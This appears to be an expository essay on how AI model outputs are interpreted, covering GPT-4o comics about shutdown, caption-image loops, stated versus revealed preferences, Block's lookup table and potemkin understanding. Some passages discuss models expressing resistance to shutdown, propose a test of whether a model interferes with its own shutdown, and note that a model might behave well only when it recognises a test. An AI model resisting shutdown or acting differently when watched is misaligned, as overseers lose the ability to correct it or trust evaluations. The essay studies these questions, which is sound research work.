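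A model that draws a comic about a robot facing shutdown may also be playing a character, since stories on that theme tend to be sad. When Šekrst asked OLMo 2 to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of the 25 entries described a human life, with walks by a river or jogs through a park. The "I" in those entries does not refer to the model, so the "I" in a comic may not either.

The third explanation is the format. A comic usually needs a conflict, and its few words leave less room for qualifications than a long text answer does. Shortening an answer can change it even without pictures. When asked "Are you conscious?", OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. When Šekrst demanded one word and no hedging, it denied this in 15 answers and affirmed it in 9.

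In the comments on *Show, not tell*, Caleb Biddulph tried to separate the effect of format from that of medium. The model also expressed resistance when he asked for short handwritten notes as plain text, but a long document requested as an image read like the usual assistant. An image was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the resistance. The tests were informal, and a handwritten note differs from a long document in tone as well as length.

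Biddulph's results favour the format explanation, but they don't rule out a gap in safety training. Training examples for assistants mostly pair a user's question with a chatty prose reply, so they may not cover short notes, just as they don't cover images. Šekrst found something similar. When she left out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to write, most of OLMo 2's trained self-description disappeared. This had a larger effect than any rewording she tried. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and much larger ones may be less sensitive.

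Even if a lack of safety training caused the sad comics, they would not be better evidence of GPT-4o's inner state than its text. Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence of an inner state only if it depends on that state. A trained denial fails this condition, and so does an affirmation copied from human writing. The 2 of 12 result in text is no better a baseline for what GPT-4o "really" prefers than the 11 of 12 result in comics.

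Image models also add attitudes when they draw things other than themselves. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) scored the cultural values expressed in generated scenes and found that most of the inspected pictures from MAI-2.6-Flash looked like posters, with added slogans and dialogue that made attitudes explicit. The slogans may be there because posters usually have them. In scenes about coping with uncertainty, 19% of the model's pictures that expressed any attitude contained two opposite ones, compared with 4 to 12% for the other systems.

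Text and images can also diverge for reasons unrelated to safety training or genre. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) trained models to draw portraits of fictional people from their names. The models drew the faces accurately but described the same features correctly in words only about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. The shutdown result also needs testing on other subjects before it is extended to them. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found political leanings in both ChatGPT's text and its pictures, but their strength and direction depended on the theme.

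### Self-portraits that people share online

Tan and eggsyntax could not reproduce some of the self-depictions that had spread widely online. People tend to post the most striking of many pictures. ChatGPT can also personalise its responses by adding a user's saved instructions, or details from earlier conversations, to the context. When it does, two people who type the same prompt give the model different inputs, and neither has the fresh context that a test needs.

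Personalisation matters even more when the prompt is about the user. In January 2026 Firstpost described a trend in which people typed "Create an image of how I treat you" and got pictures of chatbots buried in paperwork or chained to computers. Frequent requests for help with deadlines may be why a user gets an exhausted robot. To check this, the researcher could run the prompt from a new account with memory switched off.

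Some self-depictions are much more consistent. According to Gizmodo, when asked in April 2025 for a human picture of itself, GPT-4o kept drawing the same brown-haired white man with glasses. The researcher Daniel Paleka asked for a manga version, a comic and a tarot card and got the same man in each style, so the format doesn't explain him. But he may be GPT-4o's default person, unrelated to how it represents itself. The missing control is to request portraits of a librarian, a neighbour and another company's chatbot. If the same man appears in those, the self-portraits show only what GPT-4o draws when the request leaves the details open.

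### Loops of captions and pictures

Researchers can expose such defaults by having one model draw a picture from a caption and another describe the picture, then using the description as the next caption. Each round loses some detail, and the models fill the gaps with the most likely details. Psychologists have long done the same with people, having them pass a story or drawing along a chain, which gradually changes it to fit their expectations.

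In theory, a loop can reveal these expectations exactly. Let *θ* be the scene and *ω* the picture. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) sets out the assumption that whoever interprets the picture picks a scene at random with probability

*p*(*θ* | *ω*) ∝ *p*(*ω* | *θ*) *p*(*θ*)

where *p*(*θ*) is the prior, the expectation before any picture arrives. If each new picture follows *p*(*ω* | *θ*), the scenes eventually appear as often as the prior implies, whatever the starting point.

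Suppose there are only lighthouses and windmills, the prior is 80% lighthouse, and one picture in ten looks like the other kind of building. The captioner should answer "lighthouse" for 97% of the pictures that look like lighthouses and 31% of those that look like windmills. In each round, the label changes from "windmill" to "lighthouse" with probability 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.37, and from "lighthouse" to "windmill" with probability 0.09. In the long run, the share of lighthouses is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.09) = 80%, the same as the prior.

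This result doesn't hold if the captioner always gives the most probable answer. It would then label each picture by its looks, and the loop would show lighthouses half the time. If three pictures in ten were misleading, "lighthouse" would be the most probable answer for every picture, and the loop would show only lighthouses. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applied the method to GPT-4 using only text, assuming that the model draws its answers at random in proportion to their probability.

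The largest of these experiments with pictures is by Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. They connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to the captioner LLaVA and ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, from 100 varied starting prompts at seven temperatures. One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library and ended in a luxurious red room. The final pictures, which the researchers call "visual elevator music", had captions that fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors.

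The number 12 is approximate. Hintze and colleagues found 15 to 20 groups at individual temperatures but only 12 when they pooled all the captions, even though the pooled captions must contain at least as many distinct motifs as those from any one temperature. They take the drop as a sign that the temperatures share motifs, but it also shows that their way of counting groups is imprecise.

The instructions may also have shaped the motifs. In every round, LLaVA had to describe the picture "in vivid, artistic terms" in at most 50 words. That wording could turn a plain house into a dramatic one, and a hundred repetitions would compound the effect. Repeating the loops with a request for a plain list of objects would show which motifs come from the models rather than the wording. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the motifs come from stock and tourist photographs in the training data, but they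 did not vary the training data to test this.

When the group combined four generators with four captioners, the choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed per round, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. They measured change in the captions, which the captioner writes, so this doesn't show that generators have weak defaults. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) found that captions by three models differed strongly in detail and colour terms, while the pictures generated from them looked much alike. If change were measured in the pictures instead, the choice of generator might explain more of the variation.

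A loop that has settled can still change. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze explains that loops of up to 1,000 rounds sometimes switched suddenly to another stock motif after several hundred. A process that samples from a set of defaults should occasionally do this. Other loops settle faster. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), consecutive pictures of people showing emotions were very similar from the second round.

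Loops can also measure which combinations a system tends to lose. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, ran five-round loops, mainly with GPT-4o as captioner and DALL-E 3 as generator. Even a single familiar thing disappeared or changed in 26.4% of loops. For 400 pairs of things, they counted how often both members were still in the description:

*F* = number of descriptions that include both / (loops × rounds)

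With three loops of five rounds, a pair that survives in 9 of the 15 descriptions has an *F* of 0.6. Of the 400 pairs, 246 lost at least one member. Among these, *F* barely correlated (0.05) with how similar the two words were in meaning. It correlated at about 0.5 between systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen, which suggests that their defaults partly agree. However, each loop mixes the errors of the captioner and the generator, so a loss may come from either.

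The loops show what a pair of models produces when the input no longer determines the output, so they are a useful control for self-portraits. If loops that start from pictures of many different people also end with a man in glasses, that tendency is enough to explain why he appears in a self-portrait.

### Stated and acted preferences

A model's comic about a robot resisting shutdown has no effect on whether anyone shuts the model down. Economists would call the comic a stated preference, as opposed to a revealed preference, which shows in an actual choice. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing their answers about general principles with their answers about concrete scenarios, such as a runaway trolley.

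Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a trolley problem posed in a prompt is still hypothetical. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model carry out the one it chose. In one experiment, models choosing between a shorter and a longer version of the same task picked the shorter one more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, the models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored −310 on the Elo scale used in chess, meaning that a model would pick one over an otherwise similar question at the reference level about 14% of the time.

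Because the model has to do the task it picks, its choice is more than a verbal statement, but the comparison with people is imperfect. A person who picks the longer task gives up time, while it is unclear whether a model gives up anything by sorting 160 words. The results show consistent choices, which is enough to establish a disposition.

The answers a test allows also affect how well stated and revealed preferences agree. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, first in the abstract and then through hypothetical choices in written dilemmas. When both parts forced a choice between two options, Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When the abstract questions also allowed "depends" and "equal preference", the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only the firmer preferences counted. When the dilemmas allowed these answers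 as well, many models chose them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

A comic resembles the forced choice because an artist can draw a sad or defiant robot in a few panels, but "it depends" is hard to draw. Part of the difference between 2 of 12 and 11 of 12 could therefore come from uncertainty that the text could express and the comic could not.

### Separating format from disposition

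To find out which it is, the researcher can extend Biddulph's tests into a full grid of conditions, as with the wolf and the dog on two backgrounds. The model writes a short personal note or a long document, as plain text or as an image. The subject is either its own shutdown or the removal of a vending machine, told from the vending machine's point of view. The scores below are invented for illustration and show the share of responses that express distress.

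| | Plain text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Short note, the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Long document, the model | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Short note, vending machine | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Long document, vending machine | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Changing the document to a note raises the score by 0.70, changing text to an image raises it by 0.04, and changing the vending machine to the model raises it by 0.02. With these results, the format (note or document) would explain nearly all of the difference in scores. If a gap in safety training were the cause, the model's own notes and documents would show much more distress in images than in text, while the vending machine's would hardly differ. If the cause were a disposition about its own shutdown, the model's scores should differ from the vending machine's in every format.

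The grid should also include comics, paired with comic scripts in plain text. A short official form and a long personal letter would help separate the effect of length from that of tone. Each cell needs dozens of different wordings, with one response to each, so that the responses are closer to independent. Every request needs a fresh context with memory and saved instructions switched off. An assistant should transcribe the words in the images before anyone scores the text, because a scorer who sees a drooping robot may read sadness into neutral words. A second scorer can rate the drawings separately.

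A last condition would test the model's actions instead of its statements. The researcher gives the model a routine computer task, tells it that an administrator will shut it down when the task is finished, and records whether it delays the work or interferes with the shutdown. In the control, the task is the same but the notice says that the administrator will shut down an unrelated program. Unless the model recognises the test, a difference between the two would be better evidence of a disposition than sad comics are.

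## What responses can and cannot show about understanding

Suppose a vision-language model gives the right number of legs for 100 altered animals, and a researcher concludes that it understands counting. The researcher is assuming that the model would also be right about animals it hasn't been shown, that it gets its answers by counting, and that a correct count means the same for a network as for a person. A researcher who concludes from 100 wrong answers that the model doesn't understand counting is also assuming that nothing else about the task caused the failures.

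People disagree over such conclusions partly because they use the word "understanding" in two ways. It can mean a capacity, in which case a model understands counting if it counts correctly across the full range of relevant pictures. It can also mean a mechanism, such as representing each leg and adding them up. A model's responses are direct evidence of a capacity but only indirect evidence of a mechanism.

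### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that responses alone cannot show intelligence. He rejected the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He derived that view from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

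Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board.

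Block accepts that Martians with internal processes quite different from those of humans could be intelligent. He claims only that some processes, such as looking up stored replies, are not intelligent, however good the replies are.

One objection is that the list would be impossibly long. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure Block picks arbitrarily, and an hour's conversation has 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute it.

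The computer scientist Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts this but argues that it makes no practical difference. Every additional bit of unpredictable text doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover. Shieber assumes, very generously, that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. About 670 doublings would exceed that limit. English text carries about one bit per character, so a conversation of 670 characters, which takes less than a minute to speak, is too long for any table that could exist. A machine that passes longer tests must produce its replies in some other way.

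Some philosophers go further and argue that a program compact enough to exist would need to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls this argument extremely interesting but does not take a side.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether Block's lookup table is as stupid as a toaster. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by computing its results in advance and storing them. If a computer model of the human mind is possible, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into Block's table, and nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the original model should also attribute them to the table. This means that looking up answers does not by itself prove that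 the table lacks intelligence, though the argument doesn't show that the table is intelligent.

An image network also can't store a table of answers for every possible picture. With 256 possible levels for each value, there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ different colour pictures 224 pixels wide and high. But the answers to a published test of 500 items would fit on a few pages. Memorisation is therefore a serious rival explanation for correct answers when a test is contaminated, and a much weaker one when the pictures are new.

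Ruling out a lookup table still leaves many other possible mechanisms. The wolf classifier was compact and worked on new photographs, but it identified wolves by the snow in the picture. A network may also succeed without a mechanism that researchers thought the task required. In one case study, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that visual reasoning tasks may not require feedback mechanisms, contrary to earlier suggestions.

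Responses can still distinguish mechanisms that produce different responses to at least one input, such as the wolf on grass. This method cannot detect Block's table because he stipulates that its replies are always sensible. The shortcuts that researchers find in real networks produce wrong answers for some inputs, so the practical difficulty is finding those inputs.

### How much a perfect score covers

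Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all inputs of some kind, and a researcher draws *n* of them at random. The probability that the model gets every one right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 100 correct answers and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. If the true rate were higher, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. A perfect score on 20 items gives an upper bound of 14%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 correct answers with no failures.

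As with the comics about shutdown, the trials have to be independent. If success depends only on the animal, 100 pictures of ten animals amount to ten trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 3%.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. All five models in VLMBias, the test with the five-legged animals, were right about all 66 unaltered pictures. Even if those pictures had been a random sample, the bound of about 4% on the failure rate would have applied only to ordinary pictures. The models nearly always failed on altered ones.

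Shieber uses similar reasoning to argue that repeated Turing Tests can demonstrate a general capacity. He counts a machine as having the capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. By his formula, a machine below that level has less than about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of responding sensibly to more than three-quarters of 1,000 random sequences. But the formula applies only to a random sample of everything an interrogator could type. Real interrogators ask the questions that occur to them, so a machine could do well on those and badly on others.

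Software can search for failures by computing images that make two networks disagree. These images are far from random, so the failure rate on them is not an estimate of the failure rate on photographs. A single clear failure is still enough to refute the claim that a model is always right.

### When the task causes the failure

A student who knows the answer to an exam question may still get it wrong after misreading the instructions. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do in a particular situation. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to networks and asks researchers to make "species-fair" comparisons, in which a difference between people and machines cannot come merely from how each took the test.

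Comparisons between people and networks can be unfair to either. Researchers can often read a network's perception of an input directly from its outputs, but people cannot report everything they perceive. For example, some patients with damage to the visual cortex cannot say how a line in front of them is oriented, yet they do well when they have to choose between "horizontal" and "vertical". In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) used synthetic audio commands to explore how this difference between people and networks can lead researchers to misjudge the overlap between human and machine perception.

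Mitchell cites a finding that language models may have more knowledge of grammar than they can express in their answers. It comes from a broader study by Hu and Frank (2024), *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each ability, they compared two tests, one of which made more demands unrelated to that ability.

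Researchers tested reasoning both by having the model write an answer and by comparing the probabilities it assigned to answers they supplied. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive price for the coat is $3, but the correct price is $1.50. To test grammar, they both asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. Another test, of predicting the last word of a passage, also compared a direct measurement with an explicit question.

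They call the difference between the two scores the demand gap. For tests scored as right or wrong, it is

demand gap = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*b*/(1 − *b*))

where *a* is the accuracy on the less demanding test and *b* the accuracy on the more demanding one. If a small model scores 70% and 30%, its gap is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70. A large model with 90% and 80% has a gap of 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81.

Scores were generally lower on the more demanding tests, and they dropped more for smaller models. The link between model size and the drop was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, but not for problems like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten stages of its training, and its abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding tests. An ability that seems to appear suddenly as models grow may therefore have been present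 in smaller models that could not meet the test's demands.

Guessing could be a simpler explanation for some of the gap in reasoning. A model that knows nothing gets half of the two-option questions right by guessing but almost never writes the correct answer by chance. Small models know less, so guessing alone could give them a larger gap. This explanation does not apply to grammar, where guessing gives 50% on both tests, or to word prediction, which Hu and Frank scored by the probability of the correct word. The evidence is fairly weak for grammar (*p* = 0.046) and stronger for word prediction (*p* = 0.005). None of the 13 models had been trained to follow instructions, so the gaps may be smaller in chat models.

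Misunderstanding the task can also produce results that look like a psychological effect. In the Stroop task, people see colour words in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. They do better on a word that conflicts with its ink if the previous word also did. Psychologists explain this by saying that the first conflict makes people exert more control over the habit of reading.

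Xiaoyang Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, showed 13 open models pictures of two colour words and instructed them to name both inks. When the second word didn't match its ink, 12 of the models gave the correct answer a higher probability if the first word didn't match its ink either. The other model made no errors in any condition, so the task was probably too easy to reveal a difference.

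The models may have had no control to adjust. Hu acknowledges that conflict may have helped them understand the task. When the first word is "red" in red ink, reading the word and naming the ink give the same answer. When it is "red" in blue ink, a correct answer of "blue" stays in the context and makes it clearer that the task is to name the ink. To test this explanation, a researcher could begin every trial with two solved examples in which word and ink differ. If the effect disappeared, task comprehension would be the better explanation.

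### Success that would mean more in a person

Teachers infer a great deal from a few exam questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. A person who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

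"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant text valid or invalid. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any person who answers them all correctly must have the correct interpretation. For example, if people believe either that haikus have a 5-7-5 pattern, which is right, or that they have a 5-8-5 pattern, the question "Is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku?" is a keystone by itself. But a language model might use a rule that no person would, such as accepting 5-7-5 poems unless they mention a city. It would then answer the keystone correctly without having the concept.

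Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages. Human exams are valid tests for language models if the models can misunderstand only in the same ways people can. If a model can misunderstand in other ways, a good exam result is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be for a person.

To find out how often this happens, the group used definitions as keystones. Seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly:

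potemkin rate = wrong answers in use / all answers in use, counting only correctly defined concepts

For classification, the share of wrong answers is doubled so that guessing, which is right half the time, gives a rate of 1. The average rate for classifying was 0.55, which means that the models classified about 27% of the examples wrongly. The average was 0.40 for both writing and editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate for writing, 0.23, and Qwen2-VL had the highest, 0.62.

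In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that does not rhyme, and then correctly identifies the word as non-rhyming. This combination would be odd in a person, but it may reflect difficulty producing the word rather than a misunderstanding of rhyme. Similarly, a unified multimodal model sometimes answers a question correctly and then draws the wrong thing.

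The study's main weakness is that it did not measure how well people do. Its argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, but the only support is a selection of errors that the group judged no competent person would make. Plenty of students can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a story. If people with correct definitions also misclassified a quarter of the examples, a correct definition would be poor evidence of understanding in people too. The psychology examples came from Reddit posts labelled by experts, so some of the "errors" there could be reasonable disagreements.

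Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this concern with a stricter keystone that requires several correct classifications as well as the definition. Performance on further questions improved only modestly. This makes it less likely that the result comes from using definitions alone, but a comparison with people is still missing.

They also asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate request, to classify what it wrote. On a scale where 1 means no better than chance, inconsistency was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was only 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, although that model had a potemkin rate of 0.47 for classification. GPT-4o's errors therefore seem partly incoherent, as the researchers conclude, while DeepSeek-R1's could come from a stable misunderstanding of the kind people have. A model's own examples may also be easier to classify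 than the researchers', which could account for some of the difference.

In a second, automatic test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. Some answers were deliberately wrong, to catch models that approve everything. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which corresponds to a wrong grade about 31% of the time. The group calls this a lower bound because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But the test counts a slip in arithmetic or in working out a family tree as a potemkin even if the model understands the concept, so the figure is not clearly a lower bound on misunderstanding.

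The theoretical argument is stronger than these numbers, and it can help in choosing better questions. A keystone for a network has to rule out the errors that networks make. For example, asking a vision-language model how many legs it sees in a picture of a five-legged dog distinguishes counting from recalling that dogs have four legs, though few people would need that test to prove that they can count.

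### When a model recognises a test

A model may also respond differently when it classifies an input as a test. The 3/*n* bound from a random sample of test questions then does not apply to ordinary requests, even if the sample is large, because those requests are a different kind of input. Geirhos and colleagues used this principle to build networks that produce misleading visualisations.

A model can recognise a problem without showing it in what it writes. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, gave no sign of recognising the "Mary and John" task, although it remembered much of the published solution. Recognising a known problem differs from realising that somebody is running a test, but researchers cannot assume that an input was unfamiliar to a model just because the model didn't comment on it.

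A researcher can check whether a quiz score carries over to ordinary use by asking the same question in both settings. For example, the researcher could show the model a photograph of a five-legged dog, once in a multiple-choice quiz and once with a request for an accurate description to accompany it. If the model mentions five legs in 90% of the quiz answers and 60% of the descriptions, the quiz score does not carry over. The difference might still be due to the wording, since a description does not have to mention legs, so the researcher should ask for the number of legs in both settings.

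Whether a model can detect that it is being tested probably matters more for tests of dispositions than for tests of abilities. Detecting a test does little to help a model that cannot count five legs, unless it has memorised the answers. But a model that would interfere with its own shutdown could avoid doing so whenever the situation looked artificial.

### The case for behaviour and the case for looking inside

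People who consider varied behaviour sufficient evidence of understanding can point out that we judge other people and animals this way, without examining their brains. Each new kind of test also rules out some rival explanations. If a model counts correctly when the animal is unfamiliar, the background is blank, the number is unusual and the question is reworded, then recall, background and wording cannot explain its success. The remaining alternatives need more and more special rules, and Shieber's calculation shows that they cannot all be stored answers. For someone who only wants to know whether the model will count correctly, the mechanism matters only if it would change some of the answers.

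The opposing case is that a researcher can never test every input, and that the mechanism determines what the network does on the rest. Two networks can give the same answers on every picture in a test and differ on the next one. If a researcher knows that one of them recognizes wolves by the snow around them, they can predict that it will tend to fail on wolves photographed on grass, without testing such pictures. Responses alone also don't show which of several internal processes produced an answer. To find out, the researcher has to change something inside the network and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

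A linear probe can show that a network's activations contain information about the number of legs, but not that the network uses it. If changing those activations to represent five legs instead of four changes the network's answer to five, without changing its answers about colour, the network does use that information. Anthropic's researchers found evidence of this kind when they suppressed a feature linked to the word "smile" and the model drew a frown.

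Xiaoyang Hu's study shows the value and limits of intervening on a model's features. In the small model InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu found a group of features that were more active when two words in a row conflicted with their ink color, and set those features to zero. The error rate on conflicting second words rose from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word did not conflict, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it did. Answers for words that matched their ink hardly changed. The model therefore relies on these features to handle conflict between a word and its ink.

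But this does not show whether the features control a habit of reading or keep track of the instructions. A model that lost track of the instruction to name the ink colour and read the words instead would also fail on conflicting words and succeed on matching ones. After the change, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, which suggests that it understood the task less well. The features were also active in many other contexts and had no clear interpretation. A better test would remove them while the model does an unrelated task with equally detailed instructions but no conflict. If the model also failed that task, the features would not be specific to conflict.

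Looking inside a network therefore does not guarantee a correct explanation. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relied too much on pictures that make researchers feel they understand a network. One of their main examples is the saliency map, which, like an occlusion map, is supposed to mark the parts of an image that matter most. In experiments they review, many methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. Some maps closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which has no information about the network. A map that highlights a cat's ears may look convincing only because ears have clear edges.

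Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition and visualisation, but to use them to form hypotheses specific enough to be proved wrong, and to say in advance which result would count against each one. "The model understands legs" is too vague. A testable version is that the model's answer depends on the number of legs visible in the picture. If so, adding a leg should raise the answer by one, adding a stick of the same size beside the animal should leave it unchanged, and suppressing the activations for one leg should lower it by one without changing the name the model gives the animal. If the stick raises the count as often as the leg does, the hypothesis is wrong, even if the model counts the legs of ordinary dogs correctly.
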